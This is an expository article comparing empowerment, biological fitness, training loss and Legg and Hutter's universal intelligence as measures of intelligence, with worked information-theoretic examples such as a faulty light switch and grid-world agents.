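# Empowerment, fitness and loss functions as measures of intelligence

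## Empowerment, fitness, loss and intelligence defined

Researchers use empowerment, evolutionary fitness and loss to score systems that act or learn. Empowerment comes from research on artificial life, and is the number of bits of information that an agent's actions can carry into what it senses afterwards. In evolutionary biology, fitness is the expected reproductive success of an organism or a type of organism. In statistics and machine learning, loss is a measure of a system's errors that a designer chooses and training reduces.

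Empowerment, fitness and loss might each seem to measure intelligence, though none was originally meant to. A more intelligent animal should have more control over what happens to it, and probably more surviving young, while a more intelligent predictor should make fewer mistakes. Whether these links hold depends largely on what each term means, and all three have several meanings that writers do not always distinguish.

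### The loop of observation and action

An agent is any system that receives observations and chooses actions that affect what it observes next. A bacterium that senses sugar and swims is an agent, and so is a chess program. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, model an agent's interaction with its environment as a loop. Three random variables describe each time step: the sensor reading S, the action A, and R, the state of everything else, including the environment. R determines S, perhaps with some randomness, and the agent chooses A based on S. A and R together then produce the next R. The agent in this model has no memory. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a review of the early work, add a fourth variable for memory, so that an action can also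 depend on what the agent sensed in earlier steps.

### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Empowerment and the usual loss of language models both rest on information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average surprise at the outcome of a random variable:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of about 0.81 bits, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 because the outcome is certain.

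Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. It equals the uncertainty about Y, less the uncertainty that remains once X is known:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

A faulty light switch puts the lamp in the correct state nine times in ten and in the opposite state one time in ten. If someone sets the switch up or down with equal probability, its position carries about 0.53 bits of information about the lamp. If they choose up nine times in ten, this drops to about 0.21 bits, and if they always choose up, it drops to zero. The wiring is the same in all three cases, so the differences come only from how the switch is used.

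Channel capacity removes that dependence on use. It is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input probabilities can achieve:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

The faulty switch has a capacity of 0.53 bits, which is reached by choosing up half the time and down half the time. This capacity is the same no matter who operates the switch or how badly they do it.

Capacity, unlike mutual information, also has a direction, which matters for any measure of control. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't show which variable causes which. Capacity assumes that someone can set the input at will, and Salge and colleagues state explicitly that one must find the channel by intervention, setting the action and observing what follows rather than only recording which actions and outcomes tend to occur together. A barometer needle carries plenty of information about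 tomorrow's storm, but the capacity from needle to storm is zero because moving the needle doesn't affect the storm.

### Empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions, through the world, back to the agent's own sensor:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n\,;\,S_{t+n})$$

Here $A_t^n$ is the sequence of n actions that begins at time t, and $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading n steps later. The maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences. The horizon n is how many steps ahead the effects of actions count.

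An agent has zero empowerment if its hundred different actions all lead to the same reading, and 1 bit if it can reliably bring about either of two readings. Suppose an agent on an endless, empty square grid senses its own position and can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions. It can reach 5 cells in one step and 13 in two, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 (about 2.3) bits at a horizon of one and log₂ 13 (about 3.7) bits at a horizon of two. When every action has a single certain outcome, as here, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states within reach, but noise makes it harder to calculate.

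The channel has to end at the agent's own sensor. *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, a companion paper that the same three researchers published that year, gives the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result of the firing, directly or indirectly, it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Empowerment therefore depends on senses as well as muscles, and better eyesight can raise it just as stronger legs can.

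Later work has changed parts of the formula. In the original, the agent commits to its whole sequence of actions before seeing the result of the first, which engineers call open-loop control. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a closed-loop form, in which the agent observes the state as it acts, and the output is the whole path of states rather than only the last one. This form never gives a lower value than the original, because it maximizes over policies that include every fixed sequence of actions, and the path includes the last state. Researchers also usually calculate empowerment separately for each starting state, so a person in a locked room has less of it than the same person in the corridor outside.

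Even with these changes, the formula has no term for what the agent actually does. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, its body. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that empowerment depends on the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions, but not on the policy. A grandmaster and a beginner in the same chess position, with the same legal moves and the same opponent, therefore have the same empowerment.

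*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, which is the capacity, from effective empowerment, which is the mutual information that a particular policy produces. Effective empowerment measures how much of the available control the policy exercises. The paper credits the distinction to Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 doctoral thesis and notes that recent work often blurs it. In its example, a hiker maximises potential empowerment by climbing to the summit and staying there, with every trail open. Walking down different trails on different days maximises effective empowerment, because the choice of route affects where the hiker ends up. The operator who leaves the faulty switch up nine times in ten has a potential empowerment of 0.53 bits and an effective empowerment of 0.21 bits.

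In the newer paper, the input to the channel is a "skill" instead of a fixed list of actions. A skill is a label $Z$ that selects one reactive way of behaving, and the output $S_+$ is the state at a random later moment. For an agent that starts in a given state and follows policy $\pi$, effective empowerment is the mutual information between the skill and the later state, $I_\pi(Z;S_+)$. Potential empowerment is the maximum of this quantity from the same starting state, over all policies $\pi$ and all ways of choosing among the skills. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) describes potential empowerment as rating a state and effective empowerment as rating a set of policies. From here on, "empowerment" alone means potential empowerment.

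### Fitness

Biologists use "fitness" in several senses. Absolute fitness, W, is the expected number of offspring that an organism of a given type contributes to the next generation. Relative fitness divides this by the average of the population:

$$w_i = W_i / \bar{W}$$

Suppose half of an asexual population is of type A, with three expected offspring each, and half is of type B, with two. The average is 2.5, so the relative fitnesses are 1.2 and 0.8, and type A makes up 60 per cent of the next generation. If the climate worsens and both types leave a quarter as many offspring, the relative fitnesses stay the same and type A still makes up 60 per cent. But each type now has fewer than one expected offspring per individual, 0.75 for A and 0.5 for B, so both are heading for extinction. Relative fitness therefore determines how each type's share of the population changes, but not whether the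 population survives, which depends on absolute fitness.

An organism's relatives carry copies of its genes, so it can also spread those genes by helping relatives reproduce. Inclusive fitness, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964, takes this help into account. It starts with the organism's own offspring, subtracts those it owes to the help of others, and adds the extra offspring that its help gives to relatives, each weighted by relatedness (one half for full siblings in most animals). A gene for helping can spread when rb > c, where r is relatedness, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. A worker bee with no offspring of her own can therefore have high inclusive fitness if she helps her relatives reproduce.

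An organism's realised fitness can differ from its expected fitness because of chance. Suppose two genetically identical seeds fall from the same tree, one on good soil and the other on a rock. Their realised fitness is the number of offspring each leaves, which may be hundreds for the first and none for the second. Their expected fitness is the average over the places where such a seed might land, so it is the same for both. Biologists need expected fitness if "the fitter type spreads" is to explain anything, because the statement would be true by definition if fitness were defined by who happened to reproduce. They can observe only realised fitness, so they have to estimate expected fitness from many individuals.

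Over many generations even the expected number of offspring can mislead. Consider a lineage that doubles in good years and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in bad ones, with both equally common. The average factor is 1.2, which looks like growth. But factors multiply, and one good year followed by one bad year leaves 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of the original numbers. The lineage dwindles. What decides its fate is the growth rate, the average logarithm of the factor by which the lineage multiplies in each generation:

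$$g = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 W]$$

Here that is about −0.16 per year, where W stands for the factor in a given year.

In computer science, a "fitness function" is the score that an evolutionary algorithm, a program that breeds candidate designs, uses to select which candidates to keep. A person writes this score for a particular task, so in that respect it is more like a loss function than like biological fitness.

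### The hypothesis of 2005

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv started from the objection that each new task needs a new hand-written score. Living things partly solve this through homeostasis, the upkeep of variables such as body temperature and blood sugar, but which variables matter differs from one group of organisms to another. Evolution provides little guidance within a lifetime because its main signal is death. As the companion paper points out, populations are also finite and often remarkably small, so feedback through death hardly seems enough to settle how an animal should behave in every situation it may meet.

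The central hypothesis behind empowerment was that there is a local and universal utility function that may help individuals survive and thereby speed up evolution by smoothing the fitness landscape. A utility function is a rule that assigns a value to each situation. "Local" means that an agent can compute it without an endless record of past experience or knowledge of the whole world. "Universal" means that the same function serves every species, though its values depend on the body and the niche. A fitness landscape is a map on which each point is a possible organism and the height is its fitness. If the landscape is a flat plain with a few sharp peaks, small mutations make no difference until one hits a peak. If animals already have a rough sense of which situations are good for them, slightly better bodies bring slightly better survival, so the ground slopes up toward the peaks and selection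 can favour small improvements.

They proposed empowerment as the function and summarized the rule as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". They arrived at the idea through the examples of sugar around a bacterium, rank in a troop of chimpanzees and money in a bank account, all of which increase the options available. In the board game Othello, players do well to prefer positions that leave them more legal moves.

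The same sentence states the hypothesis in both 2005 papers, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (European Conference on Artificial Life) and its companion paper (IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation), so either can be credited for it. Later writers vary in which they cite, and Ji and colleagues credit the original definition to each paper in different places. The companion paper gives the fuller biological motivation.

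Both papers propose empowerment as a guide to behaviour, something for an agent to pursue when it has no more specific goal. Neither offers it as a definition of intelligence or claims that a more empowered creature is more intelligent. The 2008 paper uses the word "guide" for behaviour relevant to survival where more specific drives have not yet developed, and suggests that evolution might later turn such a general preference into specialised drives. Salge and colleagues treat empowerment as a proxy for preparedness, and preparedness as a proxy for prospective fitness. They observe that you would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle in sight. You form that preference without working out how the corkscrew affects your reproductive fitness.

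The same review splits the programme into three hypotheses. The behavioural hypothesis is that organisms without a specific goal act as if they were maximising empowerment. The evolutionary hypothesis is that adaptation by natural selection raises the empowerment of the resulting organisms. The AI hypothesis is that empowerment gives artificial agents a task-independent motivation that helps with a range of goals. The reviewers wrote in 2013 that the work so far did not conclusively support any of the three. They also named an obvious exception to the AI hypothesis, which is that an agent that maximises empowerment will not go to a state of low empowerment, even if that state is the desired goal.

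### Loss

A loss is a number, chosen by a designer, that scores a system's errors and that training reduces. For a system with adjustable parameters θ and N training examples, each an input x with a correct answer y, the usual form is an average:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the system's answer and ℓ is the penalty for one error. For a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature, ℓ might be the square of the difference between the forecast and the actual temperature. A designer who cares less about rare large errors could use the absolute difference instead, which might reverse the ranking of two programs.

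Training loss is this average over the examples that the system trained on. A system with enough parameters can reduce it to zero by memorising the answers, and may still perform badly on new examples. Researchers therefore set some examples aside from training and report the average loss on those, called the held-out loss. Unlike training loss, held-out loss can show what the system has learned about the world beyond its training examples, but only if the held-out examples are truly new and resemble the cases where someone will use the system.

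Language models predict the next piece of a text, and their usual loss is cross-entropy, the average number of bits by which a predictor is surprised by what happens. If p is the true distribution of outcomes and q the prediction, then

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The last term is the KL divergence, the extra bits of surprise caused by using one probability distribution when another is true. For the earlier coin that lands heads three times in four, a predictor that uses the true probabilities has a cross-entropy of 0.81 bits per toss. That is the coin's entropy, so no predictor can do better. A predictor that treats the coin as fair has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, and the difference of 0.19 bits is the KL divergence. A cross-entropy above zero therefore doesn't by itself mean that the predictor is wrong. Nobody knows the entropy of English text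 exactly, so it is hard to tell how much of a model's remaining loss comes from its errors and how much from the unpredictability of what people write.

### Universal intelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did set out to define intelligence. They collected definitions by psychologists and looked for what these had in common. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed the result into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Then they turned it into a formula:

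$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Legg and Hutter identify the agent with its policy π, a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action. The definition of potential empowerment leaves out the agent's policy.

Each environment μ is a rule for what the agent perceives next, given the history. Each perception consists of an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. Rewards specify the agent's goals, since one cannot explain a task to a rat or an arbitrary machine but can reward it for doing the task. Different environments reward different things.

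$V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total never exceeds 1. This keeps the sums finite, so they don't have to choose how steeply to discount later rewards. E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, including those with random outcomes.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and the factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every additional bit. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. This weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A fourth-degree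 polynomial fits the same four numbers but continues with 58, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. Under this weighting, agents that make the simpler guess score higher on average.

Under this formula, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it plays one game and fails at everything else. A crude program with a table of which actions have brought reward after each observation scores higher. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, scores highest. It weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI or compute Υ exactly, since K is not computable. The ranking of agents can also change with the choice of machine that runs the programs.

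Legg and Hutter also listed twelve properties that a test or definition of intelligence should have, and scored existing proposals against them. In one of these proposals, from 1999, Matthew Mahoney suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, with a test of how much a program can compress text. Compressing text well is mathematically equivalent to predicting it well, so he was in effect proposing to measure intelligence by cross-entropy.

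| Property | What it asks for | Legg and Hutter's rating of text compression |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | captures intelligence, and not a related quantity or a part of it | debatable |
| Informative | gives an absolute value that allows comparison | yes |
| Wide range | covers everything from very low to superhuman ability | yes |
| General | applies to anything from a fly to a learning algorithm | debatable |
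| Dynamic | takes direct account of learning over time | no |
| Unbiased | favours no culture or species | debatable |
| Fundamental | needs no revision as technology changes | debatable |
| Formal | leaves no room for misinterpretation | yes |
| Objective | does not rely on the opinions of judges | yes |
| Fully defined | leaves no part unspecified | yes |
| Universal | does not take humans as the standard | debatable |
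| Practical | allows a quick, automatic test | yes |

They gave their own measure a yes on everything except practicality. Self-assigned scores deserve some suspicion, and they concede that some of theirs are debatable, but the list itself is reasonable.

### Five criteria

Empowerment, fitness and loss can each be written as a formula, so the criteria of formality, objectivity and full definition do little to distinguish them. Most of the remaining criteria on the list reduce to five simple requirements.

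1. The measure belongs to the agent, and not to its luck or its surroundings. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks of each, "Yes or no?" Whoever answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player answers yes, and this time the man pulls out a gun and shoots. A player too dim to have noticed the pattern might have answered no and lived. That player did better and was not more intelligent. The same goes for advantages of circumstance: a person who had little schooling may know less than others and still learn as fast as they do.

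2. It compares unlike agents. IQ scores place a person within a population of people, which is no help with an octopus or a program. A general measure has to put agents with different bodies, senses and speeds on one scale, without building in the strengths of any one of them.

3. It is not tied to one goal. A score for chess measures chess. The requirement does not forbid goals, and Υ is full of them, but no single goal may decide the result.

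4. It rises with ability. Legg and Hutter check this on a ladder of simple agents. The lowest acts at random, the next keeps a table of rewards, another remembers two steps instead of one, and the last also looks two steps ahead. Each should in general outscore the one below it, and under their formula each does.

5. It can be estimated. Legg and Hutter would not insist on this for a definition. They point to randomness, which has a precise mathematical definition although no finite set of tests can establish that a sequence is random, and they warn that whoever defines a concept by its tests invites people to game the tests. For a measure, as opposed to a definition, the requirement is harder to waive. It asks only for an approximation with a known margin of error, and Legg and Hutter sketch one for Υ: generate environments from random programs, run the agent in each, and weight its scores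 by the length of the program.

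## How empowerment is calculated, and how it depends on prediction

When every action has one certain outcome, anyone can work out empowerment by counting. If you know the agent's sequence of actions A, you also know its later sensor reading S. H(S|A) is therefore zero, and the mutual information between A and S is just the entropy of the reading, H(S). Entropy is highest when all possible readings are equally likely, and the agent can make them so by picking one route to each reading and taking these routes equally often. Salge and colleagues therefore reduce the formula for a world without chance to

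$$\mathfrak{E} = \log_2 |\mathcal{S}_A|$$

where $|\mathcal{S}_A|$ is the number of different readings within the agent's reach.

An agent on a five-by-five grid with a wall around it senses which cell it is in, and can stay put or move one cell north, south, east or west. A move into the wall leaves it where it was. In two steps it can reach 13 cells from the centre, 9 from the middle of a side and 6 from a corner, so its empowerment is 3.70, 3.17 and 2.58 bits respectively.

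The agent has 25 two-step sequences, which reach the 13 cells within two steps of the centre. Five of them bring it back to the centre, and only one takes it two cells north. If it picks all 25 equally often, it lands on some cells more than others, and its actions carry 3.54 bits. To reach the maximum of 3.70 bits, it has to make all 13 cells equally likely, for instance by using one sequence for each cell, each equally often, and ignoring the other 12.

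### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

Counting outcomes doesn't work once there is noise, because different actions can lead to the same outcome by chance. The light switch that fails one time in ten still leads to two readings, but its capacity is 0.53 bits instead of 1, because 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp remain after you learn the switch's position. An even split between up and down is best here because the switch fails equally often in both positions. Most channels lack this symmetry, so calculating their capacity requires a search for the best mix of actions.

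The standard search method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It requires a table of p(s|a), the probability of each reading s after each action a. A whole sequence of actions counts as one long action. The steps, as Salge and colleagues set them out, are these:

1. Give each action a starting probability p(a), usually the same for all. None may be zero, because the later steps only multiply and could never raise it again.
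2. Calculate how likely each reading is under this mix: $p(s) = \sum_a p(a)\,p(s|a)$.
3. Score each action by how far its outcomes differ from that average. The score is a KL divergence, $d_a = \sum_s p(s|a)\log_2 \frac{p(s|a)}{p(s)}$.
4. Average the scores, weighting each by p(a). The result is the current estimate of empowerment. Stop if it has barely changed since the last round.
5. Otherwise multiply each p(a) by $2^{d_a}$, rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and go back to step 2.

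An even start would solve the faulty switch at once, so the table starts from an operator who chooses up nine times in ten.

| Round | Probability of up | Score of up | Score of down | Estimate in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.04 | 1.79 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 1.08 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The lamp is usually on at the start, so "down" has the more distinctive outcome and the algorithm raises its probability. The two scores then converge to the capacity. If the switch had a third position that turned the lamp on or off at random, the algorithm would shrink that position's probability towards zero.

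The table of p(s|a) is a predictive model of the world, and any error in it carries over into the calculated empowerment. A robot whose model treats the faulty switch as perfect will calculate an empowerment of 1 bit, almost double the true figure. Salge and colleagues therefore distinguish an agent's actual empowerment, which depends on its body and world, from the agent's own estimate, which also depends on how good its model is.

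The table also grows quickly, reaching 9,765,625 rows with five actions and a horizon of ten steps. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut that calculates empowerment over a short horizon, keeps only the few action sequences that contribute most to it, and then extends those sequences from where they end.

### Horizon and sensors

Klyubin and colleagues first mapped empowerment in a maze of ten by ten cells. At a horizon of five steps, the values ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which means the agent could reach between 11 and 46 cells, depending on where it started. At a horizon of one step, only the walls right next to the agent affect its empowerment, so an agent with a free cell on every side has the same empowerment in a small room as in an open field.

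If the horizon is too long, empowerment can become equal everywhere, and then it can't be used to choose between places. On the five-by-five grid, an agent can get from any cell to any other in eight steps, so at that horizon all 25 cells have the maximum empowerment the grid allows, 4.64 bits. Empowerment would also be equal everywhere if the agent's sensor reading included a record of all its past actions, because every action sequence would produce a different reading. Salge and colleagues call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods who have to take on limited forms before their interactions with the world have any structure.

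A horizon that is too short can also miss control altogether. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice. Nothing visible happens after the first choice, but after the second the agent gets a reading of 1 if the two choices differed and 0 if they were the same. If the agent chooses at random, neither choice alone carries any information about the reading, so adding up the information from each step gives zero. But the two choices together determine the reading, so the two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

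Weaker sensors lower empowerment and can change how places rank. If the agent on the five-by-five grid senses only which column it is in, its two-step empowerment at the centre falls from 3.70 to 2.32 bits. If it senses only whether it is touching a wall, its empowerment is 1 bit at both the centre and the corner, so the centre no longer ranks higher.

Klyubin and colleagues put a box in the middle of an open grid to show how sensing and acting interact. When the agent could both push and see the box, empowerment was highest near the box, because different routes to the same cell could leave the box in different places. When the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was equal everywhere, as if there were no box. When the agent couldn't push the box, the box was only an obstacle, and empowerment was lower near it whether or not the agent could see it.

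Suppose that a continuous reading, such as the angle of a robot's arm, equals the action plus a random error. As the error shrinks, the reading distinguishes more and more actions, and the mutual information grows without limit. The same happens if the agent can make ever larger movements. To get a finite number, researchers have to limit the range of actions and assume some noise, and two laboratories that choose different limits or noise levels will calculate different values for the same robot.

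### Knowledge and feedback

The examples so far assume that the agent knows what state it is in. Suppose instead that a light switch works perfectly, but half of all rooms have the wiring reversed. If the agent doesn't know which kind of room it is in, "up" and "down" each turn the lamp on half the time, and its empowerment is zero. If it knows the wiring, its empowerment is 1 bit. If it has a clue to the wiring that is right nine times in ten, the switch is as unpredictable to it as the faulty one, and its empowerment is 0.53 bits.

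Salge and colleagues report Philippe Capdepuy's proof that an agent's average empowerment never falls as its knowledge of the state goes from none to partial to full. Better prediction can therefore raise an agent's empowerment without any change to its body or the world.

The agent in the unknown room can also flip the switch, look at the lamp and flip again if necessary. This lets it bring about whichever final state it wants in at most two flips. It can't do this if it must choose both flips in advance, as the original definition of empowerment requires. In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios.

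*Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) describes a scenario in which it makes a large difference whether the agent fixes its actions in advance or can adjust them along the way. A narrow bridge connects a small area to a large open one, and the agent dies if it enters the water on either side. At every step, wind may push the agent to a random neighbouring cell instead of the one it chose. When the agent has to fix its actions in advance, many sequences end in the water, and empowerment drops towards the middle of the bridge before rising again. An agent that always moves towards higher empowerment therefore stays in the small area. When its later actions can correct for the wind, empowerment rises steadily along the bridge and the agent crosses.

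The two calculations give the same result when there is no wind, and the gap between them widens as the wind gets stronger. But part of this gap may not reflect control. "Process empowerment" is the largest mutual information between the final state and everything before it, including intermediate states as well as actions. Suppose a coin is tossed after the agent's first action and then left on the table, whatever the agent does. The intermediate state predicts the final one perfectly, so process empowerment is 1 bit, although the agent controls nothing. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the effects of noise, and say they chose it because a variant of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm can calculate it.

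When actions respond to observations, the mutual information between them no longer measures control. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes a robot that watches a dealer stack cards on a table. The robot waves left for a red card and right for a black one. After ten cards, anyone can work out all ten waves from the stack, so the waves and the cards share 10 bits of information, even though the robot had no effect on the cards.

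Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, removes this error by respecting the order of events. For actions A and observations O over n steps it is

$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i}\,;\,O_i \mid O_{1:i-1})$$

Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations already revealed. The robot's waves reveal nothing about the next card, so the directed information from waves to cards is zero, while from cards to waves it is 10 bits. Capdepuy defined empowerment with feedback as the largest directed information from actions to observations, over all policies that can respond to observations.

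### Potential and effective empowerment

Potential empowerment doesn't depend on the agent's policy, because the algorithm calculates it from p(s|a). Two robots with the same body, in the same state of the same world, have the same p(s|a) for every action sequence, so they have the same potential empowerment even if one plans fifty moves ahead and the other drives in circles. Salge and colleagues note that the agent may never use the mix of actions that achieves the capacity.

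A researcher can make empowerment depend partly on the quality of the planner. With feedback, the maximum is over a set of policies, and the researcher can restrict that set to policies that fit within the agent's memory and computing power. A robot with a better computer might then have more potential empowerment than an otherwise identical robot. But the researcher has to decide which limits to count, and two planners of different skill on identical hardware would still score the same.

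Effective empowerment does depend on the policy, but it doesn't reward skill either. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either variable, so

$$I(A;S'\mid s) \le H(A\mid s)$$

where s is the current state and S′ the next one. An expert with one fixed goal, who always takes the best action in a given state, has an action entropy of zero and therefore an effective empowerment of zero. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between two actions with different certain outcomes has 1 bit. Over one step, then, a coin-flipper can outscore an expert.

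If an expert's policy is deterministic, its past observations determine its actions, so the actions add no information about the next observation beyond what the past observations already provide. Every term of the directed information from actions to observations is therefore zero, however long the horizon and however skilled the expert.

The expert can score above zero only if the goal varies. Ji and colleagues measure the information between a label that selects a way of behaving and the state that follows, and the label can be a goal. Suppose someone asks for the lamp to be on or off with equal probability. An agent that always complies has an effective empowerment of 1 bit, one that succeeds three times in four has 0.19 bits, and one that ignores the request has 0 bits, even if it flips the switch at random. In this form the measure rises with competence, but it doesn't distinguish success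 from consistent failure, because an agent that always does the opposite of what was asked also gets 1 bit.

### The link to loss

Mutual information is symmetric, so one can calculate it from either end. Starting from the action gives

$$I(A;S'\mid s) = H(A\mid s) - H(A\mid S',s)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the outcome. It is easy to calculate, since the policy gives the probability of each action. The other term is the uncertainty that remains once the outcome is known, and researchers rarely know it. They can, however, train a model q to guess the action from the states before and after it. The model's loss L is a cross-entropy, so it equals the unknown term plus a KL divergence for the model's own errors:

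$$L = H(A\mid S',s) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so L is never smaller than the unknown term. Putting L in its place can only lower the result:

$$I(A;S'\mid s) \ge H(A\mid s) - L$$

Four equally likely actions have an entropy of 2 bits. If the model's loss is 0.5 bits, the actions carry at least 1.5 bits of information about the outcome.

In the corner of the walled grid, an agent chooses among the four moves equally often, without the option to stay, so its choice has 2 bits of entropy. Two of the moves run into a wall and leave it in the corner, and the other two take it to different cells. If the agent has moved, a perfect model can identify which action it took, and the loss is zero. If it hasn't, two actions are equally likely, and the loss is 1 bit. This happens half the time, so the average loss is 0.5 bits and the mutual information is 2 − 0.5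 = 1.5 bits. A worse model with an average loss of 0.8 bits would guarantee only that the mutual information is at least 1.2 bits. The potential empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, because the agent could choose its moves so that all three outcomes were equally likely.

A low loss is evidence that an agent has control only if the agent's actions vary. If the agent always goes north, a model can guess its action without error, but the entropy of the actions is also zero, so the lower bound is zero. The loss must also be measured on held-out data, because a model that has memorised its training examples can have a training loss below H(A|S′,s), and the calculated lower bound may then be higher than the true value.

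This loss measures how well a model infers causes from effects. Mutual information can also be calculated from the more familiar forward prediction, from the action to the next state, as H(S′|s) − H(S′|A,s). But this requires two learned models, one that predicts the next state with the action and one that predicts it without. Both losses are higher than the true entropies by unknown amounts, so their difference may be above or below the true mutual information. Predicting the next state is also usually harder than predicting the action, since a camera image can change in far more ways than a robot has actions.

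Estimators that use the backward bound are called variational, a term for methods that put a trainable model in the place of an unknown distribution. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* turns the bound into a reward that an agent can collect at every step:

$$r = \log q(a\mid s,s') - \log \pi(a\mid s)$$

The reward is high when the agent takes an action that its policy π made unlikely but that the model can infer from the outcome. The average reward never exceeds the agent's effective empowerment, which never exceeds its potential empowerment. An estimate can therefore fall below potential empowerment because the model infers actions poorly or because the agent doesn't use all the control it has, and the estimate alone isn't enough to tell which.

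The same bound applies to skills. If an agent uses eight skills equally often, and a model identifies the skill from the final state with a loss of 1 bit, the final state provides at least 2 bits of information about the skill. Ji and colleagues point out that the many skill-learning methods of this type raise effective empowerment. They know of no method that maximises potential empowerment at scale when states are continuous and have many dimensions, as camera images do.

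Contrastive estimators use a multiple-choice test to estimate mutual information. The model receives a starting state and an action, and must pick which of N candidate outcomes followed. If its loss is L bits, the mutual information is at least log₂ N − L bits. With 16 candidates and a loss of 1 bit, the bound is 3 bits. This bound can never exceed log₂ N bits, 4 in this case, however much control the agent has.

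The choice of decoys matters a great deal. They should be outcomes that could have followed from the same starting state. In practice it is convenient to take them from other moments in the agent's experience, and then the model can often rule them out without considering the action. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* shows that the test then measures

$$I(S,A;S') = I(S;S') + I(A;S'\mid S)$$

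The mutual information I(S,A;S′) is the sum of I(S;S′) and I(A;S′|S), and only the second term measures the agent's control. The first measures how well the current state predicts the next one, whatever the agent does. Suppose guards lock a prisoner into one of 16 cells at random, and the cells contain nothing to operate. The current cell predicts the next state perfectly and the prisoner's actions have no effect, so I(S,A;S′) is 4 bits and the empowerment is zero. An agent rewarded for high estimates of I(S,A;S′) could do well by seeking out places where nothing unexpected happens.

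### Plasticity

When an agent learns, its observations affect what it does. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) measures this influence using directed information, which also measures control. It defines an agent's plasticity as the maximum directed information from its observations to its actions across a chosen set of environments. A machine that repeats a fixed routine has zero plasticity, as does one whose actions depend only on the time or on its own earlier actions.

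Agents and environments have the same mathematical form. An agent turns a history of actions and observations into its next action, and an environment turns such a history into the next observation. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns one into the other. So in any agent-environment pair, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. When Alice and Bob play poker, each observes the other's moves, so Alice's influence on Bob is by definition the influence Bob receives from Alice.

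Abel and colleagues combine this with a conservation law that James and Peter Massey proved in 2005:

$$I(A_{1:n};O_{1:n}) = I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) + I(O_{1:n} \to A_{1:n})$$

where the last term counts only observations that came before each action. All the information that actions and observations share is either influence of the agent on the world or influence of the world on the agent. For the robot that waves at cards, the split is 0 and 10 bits. Abel and colleagues extend the law to any two stretches of time, so that one can ask, for instance, how last week's observations affect today's actions.

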